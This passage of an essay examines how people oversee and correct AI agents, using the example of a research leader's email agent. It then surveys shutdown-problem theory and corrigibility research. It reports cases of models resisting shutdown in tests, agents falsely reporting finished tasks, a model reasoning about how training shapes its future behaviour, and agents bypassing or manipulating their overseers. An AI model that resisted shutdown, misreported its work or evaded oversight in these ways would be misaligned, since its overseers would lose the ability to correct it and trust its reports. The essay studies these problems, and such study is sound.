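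The engineers' question of whether, and how often, harm occurs before anyone can act is a factual one, and it remains open. Some disagreement also remains about what people should demand. Manheim and Homewood want proof that a method is sufficient before anyone relies on it, and Nyholm wants to know who is controlling whom.

None of these writers discusses the misdirected email, so the verdicts below apply their definitions to it:

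| Account | She stops it at 2:06 | She finds it at six |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Homewood | Oversight that triggers control, or a correction if the agent alone is the system | Oversight without control |
| Chin and colleagues | In control of confidentiality if she would reliably catch such replies | Not in control of confidentiality, perhaps still in control of publishing first |
| Nyholm | Control by monitoring and stopping, though the agent did not follow her wishes | No power to stop this email, some power to change the agent |
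| Vacek | Considerable control, if she can usually do this | Too little control over confidential mail |
| Lee | No verdict on one email, since his claim concerns technology as a whole | The same |
| Watson and Brezovec | She blocked a message without commanding the agent | She can perturb the agent with a new instruction |

One successful stop is weaker evidence of control than the middle column might suggest. She checked only every half hour, so she may just have been lucky at 2:06. Chin and colleagues would want to know how well her checks worked on all the other afternoons.

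The two versions of the story also leave out the awkward case in which she notices at 2:15, five minutes after the email has gone, and phones the journalist, who hasn't opened it and agrees to delete it. The agent's action has taken effect, so this is after-the-fact correction, and Manheim and Homewood would class it with the bank that reverses a fraudulent transfer. Yet she has acted before the harm, just as she did at 2:06. She now depends on the journalist's goodwill, though, rather than only on a working button, and her call would tell a less cooperative journalist which attachment to open.

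## How control changes as the human does less

The research-group leader caught the misdirected email at 2:06 because her agent held each reply for ten minutes. She could instead have made it wait for her approval, or let it send every reply immediately and read the log later herself. Suppose she tries all three arrangements with the same agent, doing less each time.

### Five steps down

She begins by approving every reply. The agent handles 40 messages an hour, and with practice she can review each draft in 45 seconds, so approval takes 30 minutes an hour, or four hours a day. An error she recognises does no harm, because the agent has not sent the draft yet. She also saves time, since writing 40 replies herself at two minutes each would take 80 minutes.

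*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, disputes that such savings can come with real oversight, because properly checking a general-purpose model's analysis takes the time and expertise that the police force hoped to save. This is true of only some drafts. The group leader can spot a wrong surname or a rude sentence in 45 seconds, but to judge whether the agent should have refused a meeting, she has to open her calendar and think about who is asking, which is the work she wanted to delegate. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds that people review less well when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

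Next she lets each reply go out after ten minutes unless she stops it. This veto saves her time mainly on the replies she doesn't read, so she saves almost none if she still reads them all.

Then she gives up the queue and reads a log every evening instead. After that she stops reading the log and relies on rules she wrote beforehand, such as a ban on attachments. Finally she drops the rules and just tells the agent to handle her mail.

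| What she does | Can prevent | Can reverse | Can only learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every reply | Any error she recognises in a draft | A wrong booking she missed | A leak she missed |
| Vetoes within ten minutes | Any error she recognises in time | A wrong booking she missed | A leak she missed |
| Reads a daily log | Repeats of today's errors | A wrong booking, or a refusal if the slot is still free | Today's leak |
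| Sets rules and stops looking | Errors that a rule covers, such as leaks by attachment | Only what somebody reports to her | Only what somebody reports to her |
| Nothing | Nothing, unless she stops using the agent | Only what somebody reports to her | Only what somebody reports to her |

Her control shrinks unevenly from one row to the next. A log she reads in the evening comes too late to stop a manuscript from leaking, but a ban on attachments prevents the leak and takes none of her time. The ban doesn't prevent errors she failed to foresee.

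She can also oversee some replies more closely than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using different arrangements for different stakes, with approval required only above some value or for vulnerable people. If she approves only attachments and refusals to students, and these make up 24 of the day's 320 replies, she spends 18 minutes on approvals instead of four hours.

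Someone still has to sort the messages correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts sending an email in a middle tier, where the agent acts and the user can undo the action. For the group leader this would be a mistake unless the mail system holds each message for a while, because she can't undo an email that a journalist has read. The guide also suggests that developers consider removing the approval step for any type of action that users always approve. She might always approve refusals to students, since each one looks sensible by itself, and the system would then stop requesting her approval.

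### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux think the move from approval to veto is a different kind of change from the others. Nothing takes effect without the approval of a human in the loop, while a human on the loop can only change what would otherwise happen.

Older scales of automation place human approval and human veto at adjacent levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Baum and Laux take their example from a version published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The scale presents the move from level 5 to level 6 as a small increase in machine authority, like every other step.

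Suppose the group leader teaches for two hours. If the agent needs her approval, she returns to 80 waiting replies, about an hour's reading. If she instead has ten minutes to veto each reply, about 73 of the 80 have already gone out. At an error rate of 1%, there is a roughly even chance that at least one of those contained an error. Her silence blocks a reply under the approval rule but lets it go out under the veto. A longer window reduces the damage from a short absence, but even with a full day to veto, replies still go out unchecked if she is ill for a week.

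A timeout setting can turn an approval step into a veto without changing what the user sees on her screen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to decide what happens when a user does not respond in time, and one of its options is to proceed with a safe default. If that default is to send the reply, it goes out unless she stops it, even if the button still reads "approve".

A gate protects people when she is absent, but not when she is inattentive. If she presses "send" 320 times without reading, every error goes out, just as it would have without a gate. Baum and Laux therefore argue that approving outputs is not enough to make someone an overseer, who must also be ready and able to intervene effectively. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review students' chats with an AI system, adopts this view and concludes that a gate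 passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

Users of agents often hold both roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents which ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. The group leader has a reason to approve quickly because she wants her inbox empty, but as overseer she has a reason to slow down. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second, independent person who reviews patterns rather than single replies. A careful approver can still prevent more errors than anyone else on the scale, however their classification labels her.

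### Which decision a correction changes

Baum and Laux divide correction from outside the loop into three kinds. Synchronous correction happens while the human can still change the output, as when the group leader stops a reply in the queue. Asynchronous correction follows a later review and changes how the system behaves from then on. In anticipatory correction, the human sets limits and standards before the system acts. They hold that only synchronous correction changes the individual decision, while the other two change the process that produces decisions.

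The length of the delay does not matter for this division. If all mail waits until seven in the evening and she reviews it at six, she can still prevent every error she finds. Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency", and their example is an organisation that releases decisions only after a batch review. By their definitions, that example looks more like a gate, since nothing takes effect without the review. Her evening review is a veto only if the mail goes out at seven whether or not she has looked at it.

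Their claim about individual decisions also needs a qualification. If a ban on attachments stops the manuscript from reaching the journalist, her rule clearly changed what happened to that message. But she made no judgment about it, and the same ban would have blocked a harmless photograph of the laboratory. Unlike a rule, a veto lets her respond to details of a case that she hadn't thought of beforehand.

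One person can also have different kinds of control over different parts of a system. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver must confirm each lane change, can override the car's choice of route, and can adjust the sensitivity of the emergency brake in advance, but could never react fast enough to correct the braking itself. What a person can see also varies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one action. For example, the group leader may approve "send the collaborator the manuscript" and never see which address the agent picked.

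On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux said that people need technical tools, including AI, to oversee agents meaningfully during a run, because agents work so fast. Suppose a second program flags 32 of the day's 320 replies, including two of the three with errors. The group leader reads the flagged replies in 24 minutes and has a chance to stop both errors. This is a very good use of her time, but her veto now covers only the kinds of error that the program can detect, which may never include a polite refusal to a student.

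### Five roles for a user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed the agent to operate without the user's involvement. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every action. The last column applies their levels to the correspondence agent.

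| Level and role | What the user does | In the correspondence example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work, and calls on the agent or approves its actions | She asks for a draft and sends it herself. |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any point | She answers students and can finish any reply the agent has begun. |
| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent does most of the work | The agent asks how she ranks students against funders. |
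| 4. Approver | Responds when the agent is stuck or reaches a risky action | The agent asks before it sends an attachment. |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can switch everything off | She can shut down the agent but cannot edit a reply. |

The paper's example is a request for a report on what generative AI has done to the US economy since ChatGPT appeared. The model and its tools stay the same at all five levels. At level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to approve or reject that choice. At level 5, it writes the report without asking.

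The user approves actions at both level 1 and level 4, but at level 1 she must approve every action, and at level 4 only the few considered risky. Her protection at level 4 therefore depends heavily on who decides which actions are risky. She can name some conditions beforehand, but if she hasn't mentioned attachments and the agent treats them as harmless, it will never ask her about them. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade a bored approver to accept risky actions.

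The scale has no separate level for the ten-minute veto. That is reasonable because the scale measures how much the agent asks of its user, but it makes the scale a poor guide to what she can stop. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that can earn its own income once a user clicks "approve" is about as risky as one that needs no click.

They also propose a test in which an evaluator first runs the agent without help and rates it at level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. Otherwise the evaluator keeps increasing human involvement until the agent succeeds. A clumsy agent that acts without asking would need a lot of help to succeed, so it would get a low rating even though its user might have no way to stop it. The low rating matters because *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* has adopted the five levels and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones.

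### Moving the work before and after the run

Sheridan divided a human supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues assign planning and teaching to the specification phase of an agent's run, monitoring and intervening to the action phase, and learning to the inspection phase. A group leader who approves every reply spends nearly all her effort on the action phase. Automation leaves her less that she can do well in this phase than in the others, because her attention drifts and watching everything would cancel the benefit of delegating. Baum and colleagues conclude that she should put more of her effort into specification and inspection.

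Managers already delegate to people in this way, setting goals beforehand and judging results afterwards. This works partly because a human assistant has learned from training and colleagues what matters in a research group, and the manager can ask whether he understands why something is important. An AI agent has no such history in the group, and a conversation may not change how it behaves later. The principal therefore has to write down the broader reasons for the work, such as her commitment to students, that a human assistant might already know.

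Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda. It states the conditions under which the agent may act for her, in a form that the agent can follow and she can inspect and revise. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here for her correspondence:

| Content | What she specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first | Answer routine mail within a day. Supervision comes before press work. |
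| Authorisation boundaries | What it may and may not do | Never send unpublished work outside the institute. |
| Considerations | Values and commitments for cases that the rules do not settle | Students often ask late because they get stuck late. |
| Escalation triggers | When it must hand a decision back | Ask before refusing a third student in one week. |

Her roles as a supervisor and a member of the institute already supply much of this. The considerations are harder to turn into rules, because a new fact can cancel a reason that normally holds. In Baum and colleagues' example, she may usually decline unsolicited media requests, but not when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. They therefore want an agenda to contain reasons as well as rules. This requires more judgment from the agent, and they cite research in which language models handled tidy ethical examples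 well but struggled to pick out what mattered when the examples contained irrelevant detail, as an inbox does.

An agenda only states what a person wants unless a working mechanism gets the agent to follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to that person's reasons, build limits into how it makes decisions, or put limits around it, such as a mail server that rejects attachments.

### A week of refusals

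The agenda goes through a cycle of specification, running and inspection. Baum and colleagues call this cycle a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. Their example of the neglected students shows why one round is not enough.

Suppose 30 people, ten of them students, ask for meetings in the first week (the numbers are invented). The agent refuses twelve requests, each for a sensible reason, and eight of those come from students. On Friday the group leader sorts the log by sender and finds that the agent refused 80% of the students and 20% of everyone else. If she had approved each refusal herself, she would have seen the eight student refusals scattered among 1,600 replies.

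She had never written down that students come first, and she may not have known how much this mattered to her until she saw those figures. Baum and colleagues say inspection should also find cases where the agent had to choose between reasons she had not ranked, and give other people, including the students, a chance to object.

She now reserves Thursday afternoons for supervision and adds the trigger about a third refusal. In the second week, the agent stops before turning away a third student and asks her. Because she set that rule in advance, she can step in while the decision is still open, so her correction is synchronous for this student, though it is asynchronous for the eight students from the first week. She can invite them back, but someone who needed advice before a Wednesday deadline has already missed it. She also had to see the pattern once before she knew what to count, and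 the next pattern may not involve students.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

Suppose her agenda was sound and she inspected the agent's work carefully, but a confidential draft leaks in a way she could not have predicted from the earlier logs. Baum and colleagues hold that she must still answer for it. They adopt Maximilian Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability, an obligation to explain and justify that does not depend on fault. The word "strict" comes from law, where some offences require no intention or negligence.

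She can owe an explanation for what the agent did without deserving blame. She might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by showing that something was wrong but she could not reasonably have known. She deserves blame only if she can do neither. The collaborator whose draft leaked is entitled to ask her for an explanation either way, even if she can't reconstruct why the agent sent it.

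The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to respond to, and nobody could have responded to an unforeseeable leak. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. She had no opportunity to stop this leak when it happened, but she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, which she had again each time she revised the agenda.

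This is a plausible account of what she owes her collaborator, but it can't establish that she was in control. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe long-term delegation at dozens of items an hour as "precisely the renunciation of such control", meaning control over the particular message that does the harm. They ask whether her agenda and inspections were adequate for her role.

Other people can be answerable too. If her agenda was reasonable and the agent failed to follow it, the provider must answer for the failure. She and the provider may both be fully answerable for the same leak, since one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. The theory does not settle who should pay compensation.

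### When the conditions are missing

A firm could appear to have control by producing an agenda, a log and a dated list of revisions without anybody changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and admit that their framework makes the illusion of control easier to detect but does not prevent it. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn that a badly designed arrangement gives people responsibility for preventing harm but no real power to do so.

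The cycle also requires a lot from the principal. Approving every reply takes the group leader 20 hours a week, so spending even five hours on inspection and revision instead would save her a lot of time. But no one has measured how long she would need to do this well. Baum and colleagues expect the practice to fail if she lacks good tools and protected time. Her employer's policy may also stop her from writing the rules she thinks are right.

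Baum and colleagues limit the theory to a single principal. If five professors share an agent, or the group leader's agent arranges a meeting with a funder's agent, several people may have set conflicting terms, and none of them may have caused the result alone. They think the theory could be extended to cover this but do not attempt it. This is a serious gap because the theory is about systems that deal with other systems.

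Even with one principal, the technology has to meet three conditions. She must be able to express her reasons without reducing them to a list of rules. She must be able to compare what the agent did with the agenda, which a million justifications that no human can read would not help her do. Her revisions must also reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect the next run. Baum and colleagues doubt that current systems meet these conditions in any demanding sense. They cite, among other evidence, a test in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Reports like that would make her Friday inspection nearly worthless.

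They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it, organisations should wait to deploy them. This may not apply to their own main example, the correspondence agent, which is probably not high-risk in the legal sense. They would also treat proof that nobody can meet the conditions as a reason not to deploy the agent, never as a reason to change the conditions. Someone who expects large benefits from an agent will want evidence that the cycle reduces harm, which the paper leaves to future experiments.

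### Rules as control and rules as design

An architect who leaves out a door limits where people can walk for decades, but we would not say she controls anyone's walk. Similarly, the group leader has designed her correspondence without controlling it, if her rules are like the missing door.

Baum and Laux set three conditions that separate anticipatory correction from design: the system is already in operation, the correction concerns a particular use of it, and the human can inspect the results and revise the limits. They give the last condition the most weight, and treat a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design. The ban on attachments counts as anticipatory correction if she reads the logs and later allows published papers through. A built-in limit that only the provider can change may give the provider control, but for her it is just a feature of the product.

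The test works well for repeated tasks and less well for single ones. Suppose she lets the agent submit a grant application overnight. Her rules seem to pass, because she can revise them in the morning before the agent goes on to other work. But the funder accepts only one application a year, and however good her rules were, she could not correct them in time to change this one.

The test is also too easy to pass if being able to revise the rules is enough. A group leader who never opens the log is as able to change her rules as one who reads it every Friday. Baum and colleagues require that the principal actually inspect and revise. By that standard, setting rules can give the group leader control over how her agent tends to treat students from month to month, but what happens to any one message depends on whether an earlier rule happened to fit it.

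All of this assumes that revising the document changes what the agent does. The revision has failed if she tells the agent on Friday to stop refusing students and it still refuses them on Monday.

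## Whether an agent would accept correction

If the group leader's agent still refuses students on Monday, it has probably just misread Friday's instruction. Theorists have paid more attention to the possibility that an agent has a reason to keep people from stopping or changing it. All the arrangements the group leader has tried assume that her agent has no such reason.

Suppose an agent scores one point for each message it answers and always picks the action with the highest expected score. By noon it has answered 160 of the day's 320 messages. It will end the day with 160 points if its operator switches it off then and 320 if she doesn't, so anything that makes a noon shutdown less likely raises its expected score. It has this incentive even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do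 so if it has been switched off.

A new goal looks just as bad to this agent. If she wants it to answer students well instead, it will answer fewer messages, and it judges the change by the goal it has now. It might even work out that she meant the new goal all along, but this would not affect its score. ("Wants" and "prefers", said of an agent, mean here only that one option scores higher than another.)

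Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out a gap in this argument. Staying on may help the agent with one goal without helping with everything it pursues. If the agent also lost 500 points for defying an instruction, it would do better to shut down. This is true, but someone has to set the point values, which is harder than it looks.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, it repairs it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves people's ability to correct both it and any systems it creates. For example, if the correspondence agent hands part of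 the inbox to a second agent, people must be able to correct the second one too.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never has an incentive to resist correction, because they thought it unwise to build one that wants to resist but can't. They write that if a toaster design burns the bread, nobody should fix it by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They see penalties for deception as the same kind of fix, because an agent that gains by misleading people would still have a reason to look for ways around the penalty.

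"Corrigibility" reduces the problem to a single shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they press it, the agent should shut down. Otherwise, it should do its normal job. The agent should neither prevent a press nor cause one, and any agents it creates should also obey the button.

### Why rewarding shutdown fails

The obvious solution is to give the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose its normal work is worth 10 points and there is an even chance of a press. By giving up one point's worth of work, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected score then depends on the reward for shutting down:

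| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent tries to prevent a button press if it gets no reward for one, and tries to cause one if the reward is 20. People press such a button when an agent misbehaves, so an agent that is rewarded for a press but can't reach the button itself would have a reason to misbehave.

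In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If influencing the press loses the agent a tenth of a point instead of a whole point, the range narrows to 9.775–10.025. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent that can give up points to change the chance of a press will do so to prevent one when the reward is low enough and to cause one when the reward is high enough. A safe reward has to match what the agent expects from carrying on, and that expectation changes as it works.

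*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building AI that seeks shutdown. If such a system could reach its off-button, it would press it, and if it found a way to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone. The paper treats manipulation as a less serious danger than Soares and colleagues do. Its argument is most convincing when the agent can reach the button, but Soares and colleagues were worried about an agent that can't.

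*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed another approach, which is to make the agent indifferent to the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the reward for shutting down adjusts automatically to equal the reward the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. This agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not give up any reward to make a press more or less likely.

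Unfortunately, the agent won't give up anything to keep the button working either. If it writes software for heavy machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button.

The adjusted reward can also lead the agent to arrange for the button to be pressed after bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects an average of 5 points from watching the toss. It could instead build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 points if the button isn't pressed, and the adjusted reward would give it the same 10 points if the button is pressed. The agent therefore builds the device, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

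Soares and colleagues did not find a solution. They also doubted that "shut down" would be easy to define for an agent in the middle of a large task, such as constructing a building, because stopping all its machinery at once might endanger people nearby.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues changed the agent's goal instead of the reward attached to the button. Their agent tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is, so it treats her decision to stop it as evidence. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her either to let it proceed or to stop it.

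Suppose an agent can take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who always knows whether the action is good or bad will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Leaving the decision to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is 4 more than acting at once.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

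0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting is worth 2, and waiting for the human's decision is worth more than that only if her probability of error is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, so the agent does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to a lightning strike, from which the agent learns nothing about whether the action was good.

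More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good and e the probability that the human misjudges it. Waiting for her decision is worth 10(p − e), and acting without it is worth 10(2p − 1). If p is at least one half, the agent defers only if e is less than 1 − p, the probability that the action is bad.

This condition gets harder to meet as agents improve. An agent whose replies are good 99% of the time would wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Even with a perfect overseer, waiting is worth 9.9 points and acting 9.8, so waiting loses its advantage if the interruption subtracts more than 0.1 points. Higher stakes can restore that advantage. If the one bad reply in a hundred leaks a manuscript and loses 1,000 points instead of 10, acting is worth −0.1 points, while waiting for a perfect overseer is still worth 9.9.

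Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the agent than acting immediately or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be good or bad. If the agent is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes the wrong choice.

For imperfect humans, they replaced the flat error rate used above with one that falls as the stakes rise. They also assumed that the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

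Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where E[π′] measures how strongly her willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and her competence. The second is what the agent would lose if she overrode it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

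An agent is sometimes right to ignore an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that can ignore its off switch must judge whether its passenger is competent, and it may treat a competent adult like the toddler.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure of its own estimates as possible, because too little confidence makes it ineffective. The loss of effectiveness is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

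### An agent that is wrong about what people value

The deference result assumes that the agent's uncertainty includes the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when it doesn't. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns what a human values from what she does.)

In his example, a safe option is always worth 1 to the human. A risky option is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only she knows which. In one system out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent scores the −50 as +54. The faulty agent therefore thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it will choose the risky option whatever she tells it.

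In one run out of twenty, the agent is faulty and the risky option is bad. The human overseer loses 50 in each of these runs, an average of 2.5 across all runs, which is more than she can make up in the others. A stop button doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. But if programmers hard-code the agent to obey the button, she can ask for the safe option and stop any agent that takes the risky one, which gives her 0.9 on average. This protection fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which the button works.

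Soares and colleagues had anticipated the problem with a cruder example. Programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, so it drugs people to find out. The programmers try to switch it off, but their protests don't make it doubt the goal, because it is uncertain only about which drug to use.

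Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, and that one that does might still not learn people's actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasizes a point Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted, that if an agent can get elsewhere the information a human would provide, it may have a reason to bypass the human, learn what it needs and decide alone. The correspondence agent, for example, could learn a lot about the group leader from her old letters without asking her.

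### When human and agent see different things

Even a well-informed agent with the right goal may do better by sometimes not asking its user. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

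| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she has to answer without seeing the code. She says no if she has the old system, because running the code would give −1 on average, and yes if she has the new one, because the average is then 2. This policy gives them an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The best policy therefore bypasses her half the time, even though the AI shares her goal and she reasons perfectly.

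If the AI could tell the human which code it had, she could decide every case correctly and their average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when either side can share everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without loss. But in some games, giving the human more information or letting the two exchange only short messages makes the agent defer less under the best policy.

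These results assume one round, a rational human, and that asking takes no time or effort. The group leader spends 45 seconds on every draft she reads. If she sees the reply without the earlier correspondence, she is in the same position as the user who can't see the code.

### Agents without a preference about shutdown

Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that a wide class of agents will reliably try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed if they prefer what they expect without a press, and to cause a press if they prefer what they expect after one. An agent that makes fine enough distinctions to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The proof's conditions include that the agent has consistent preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and cares only about what results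 from interfering with the button, never about the interference itself.

Thorstad disputes the condition about interference, using the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but if his owner tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it. An agent might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. The request could give it evidence that carrying on is dangerous, or it might care about respecting people's wishes. This is a fair reply to the theorem, but it assumes the agent already has the right attitude to requests, which is what designers are trying to ensure.

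Thornley's solution is to drop the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. A person may be unable to say whether she would be better off as a lawyer or a musician, even if one of the jobs paid an extra pound. If she were exactly indifferent between them, the extra pound would decide her choice. Similarly, an agent can have preferences between runs of the same length but none between a shorter run and a longer one. A small bonus for staying on would then give it no reason to resist shutdown.

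Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried this in small grid puzzles, where agents collect coins and can press a button to extend the game. Thorstad reports that the trained agents chose almost evenly between short and long games and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each. But such an agent picks the short game about half the time, even when the long one offers far more coins. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety.

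*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means the agent considers its other goals only to choose between options that follow the instruction equally well. No number of answered messages could then outweigh an instruction to stop. The priority applies to whichever instruction the human gives, "shut down" or "stay on", so the agent has no reason to seek shutdown either.

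Researchers have proved that when a human reasons imperfectly, an agent will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she values. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee deference. Forcing her to choose between things she can't compare can weaken the agent's reason to defer to her. If she gives an hour to a student one day and to a funder the next, the agent may take this inconsistency for a mistake.

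Other recent work doesn't rely on uncertainty about human preferences. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks some aims strictly above others. It proves corrigibility in a one-round adaptation of Garber and colleagues' game, then extends the result to many rounds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch game assumes an agent that is already trying to serve a human's interests, which is itself hard to achieve. It gives a way to modify any goal so that the agent meets four of the five requirements for the button, and an extension for the remaining one, which concerns any agents it creates. *The Oversight Game* (2025) asks when people should use their limited capacity for oversight, which is closer to the group leader's daily problem than what an agent should infer about her values.

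### Whether real agents fit the models

Proofs like these can show that certain assumptions are enough for an agent to accept correction, or that others rule it out, but not whether a real agent meets those assumptions. Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, and they can't look inside it to find the error rate it attributes to its user. They can only learn how it responds to someone trying to stop it by testing it.

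Thorstad discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, which put shutdown above everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

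The models' resistance to shutdown looks more like confusion about conflicting instructions than a determination to survive. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, and concludes that the experiment is weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. That seems right, and the models are more than a year old. Still, an overseer needs a stop instruction that works the first time, however she words it. Benavoli and colleagues note that most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to take precedence over the user's.

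Developers also correct models by retraining them, and some models now reason about this. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In these transcripts, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models through training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to produce this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that did not mention training.

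In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them later. Soares and colleagues predicted similar behavior in 2015 for an agent that learns its programmers want to change its goals. The GLM-5.3 transcripts show the kind of reasoning such an agent would need, but they do not show that the model resisted correction or had bad goals to protect.

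Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI found a related problem in one of its own training runs, where the model's reasoning about its situation became so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested or trained. If developers can't tell, they can't be sure that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

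### Control or cooperation

Suppose the correspondence agent always stops when the group leader asks. It is still debatable whether she controls it or merely has its cooperation.

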